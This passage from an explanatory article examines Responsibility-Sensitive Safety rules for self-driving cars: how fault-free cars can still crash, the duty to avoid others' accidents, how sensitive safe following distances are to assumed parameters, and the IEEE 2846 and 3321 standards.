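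*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed about 14.3 million data points from recordings of ordinary traffic. Just over half of the drivers kept strictly to a safe-distance rule, and most of the others broke it only slightly. The average compliance score was 0.867, where 1 means full compliance. These figures don't show how learning agents respond to such drivers. There seem to be no controlled experiments that vary the share of compliant agents and count the collisions.

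### Blameless and still hit

RSS guarantees much less when only one car complies than when every car does. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) states the guarantee for one car as a theorem that a car following the policy won't be responsible for an accident, though it may still be in one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when a car is too close to stop. The car hits the pedestrian but isn't responsible. In another of their examples, a car follows a leader at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. The follower can't swerve because another car is beside it, so it crashes into the stationary one. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader would brake properly for any obstacle. The leader broke the rule but wasn't in the crash, so neither of the cars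 that collided is clearly responsible.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) searched simulations for failures and found a collision between a car and a pedestrian in which one party behaved properly at every step under a subset of the RSS rules. Response delays also make blame harder to assign. The 2018 verification paper points out that two cars may assign different start times to the same dangerous situation, and blame depends on what each car did after that time.

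A cost budget, by contrast, counts every collision. Suppose the first robot at the passage has priority and always goes, but outsiders ignore its priority in 15 per cent of meetings. The robot is never at fault, yet its expected cost is 0.15 per meeting. To meet the budget of 0.1, it must yield in about a third of its meetings. A robot that is penalised only for collisions it causes has no incentive to learn to yield when it has priority.

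RSS also includes a duty to avoid other people's accidents. If another driver breaks the rule, a car must take evasive action when it can do so without causing a second crash. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page gives this duty precedence over lane markings. In the earlier example where the front car brakes at 10, a rear car that can brake at 8 would have to do so, and would stop with about 25 metres to spare. But the duty helps only if such a manoeuvre exists. The car also plans the manoeuvre by assuming that the other driver's current acceleration will continue, and an adaptive driver may do something else.

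### Choosing the numbers, and the standards

The safe distance depends heavily on parameters that no car can measure exactly. The next table varies the example in which both cars drive at 20 metres per second.

| Assumption | Safe distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| Original values | 56.5 |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds instead of 1 | 34.1 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 instead of 4 | 36.3 |
| Front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 | 61.5 |
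| Wet road halves both braking rates | 92.0 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 |

Cautious values can make the rule impractical. Hasuo cites an example from the literature with a response time of 0.3 seconds and the other values as above. At 30 metres per second, the safe distance is about 70 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that motorway drivers commonly keep much less than 45. If the rear car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the safe distance drops to 31 metres, so the choice of this one braking rate determines whether normal traffic counts as dangerous.

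*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes the most thorough criticism of this kind. Road conditions vary so widely that values safe in all of them leave a car little freedom to drive. A designer can use different values for different conditions, but the car may then misjudge which conditions it is in. With the original values, another 0.1 seconds of response time also adds 3.3 metres to the required safe distance. This matters when offloading driving services adds delay, as in work such as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

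Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that choosing the parameters means trading safety against usefulness. They propose that regulators set them, with separate values for robots, human drivers and icy roads. Hasuo adds that a proper response can include swerving as well as braking, which allows shorter distances. He acknowledges that each proof covers only one type of traffic situation and that a complete set would take enormous effort. He also notes that perception errors can cause a rule that is correct in theory to fail.

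Standards bodies have adopted explicit assumptions without prescribing one formula. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published standard 2846, which defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE (2025) followed it with recommended practice 3321, which helps developers apply the assumptions and find values for them. An amendment, 2846a, covers more situations and types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. The report lists eight voting companies in the working group, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox, but not Mobileye.

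IEEE's working group on behavioural safety states that the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Companies that use the same procedure to find values may still find different ones. If one company's cars may brake at up to 9 metres per second squared and another's assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8, a following distance of 56.5 metres is 2.8 metres too short, even if both companies followed the recommended practice.
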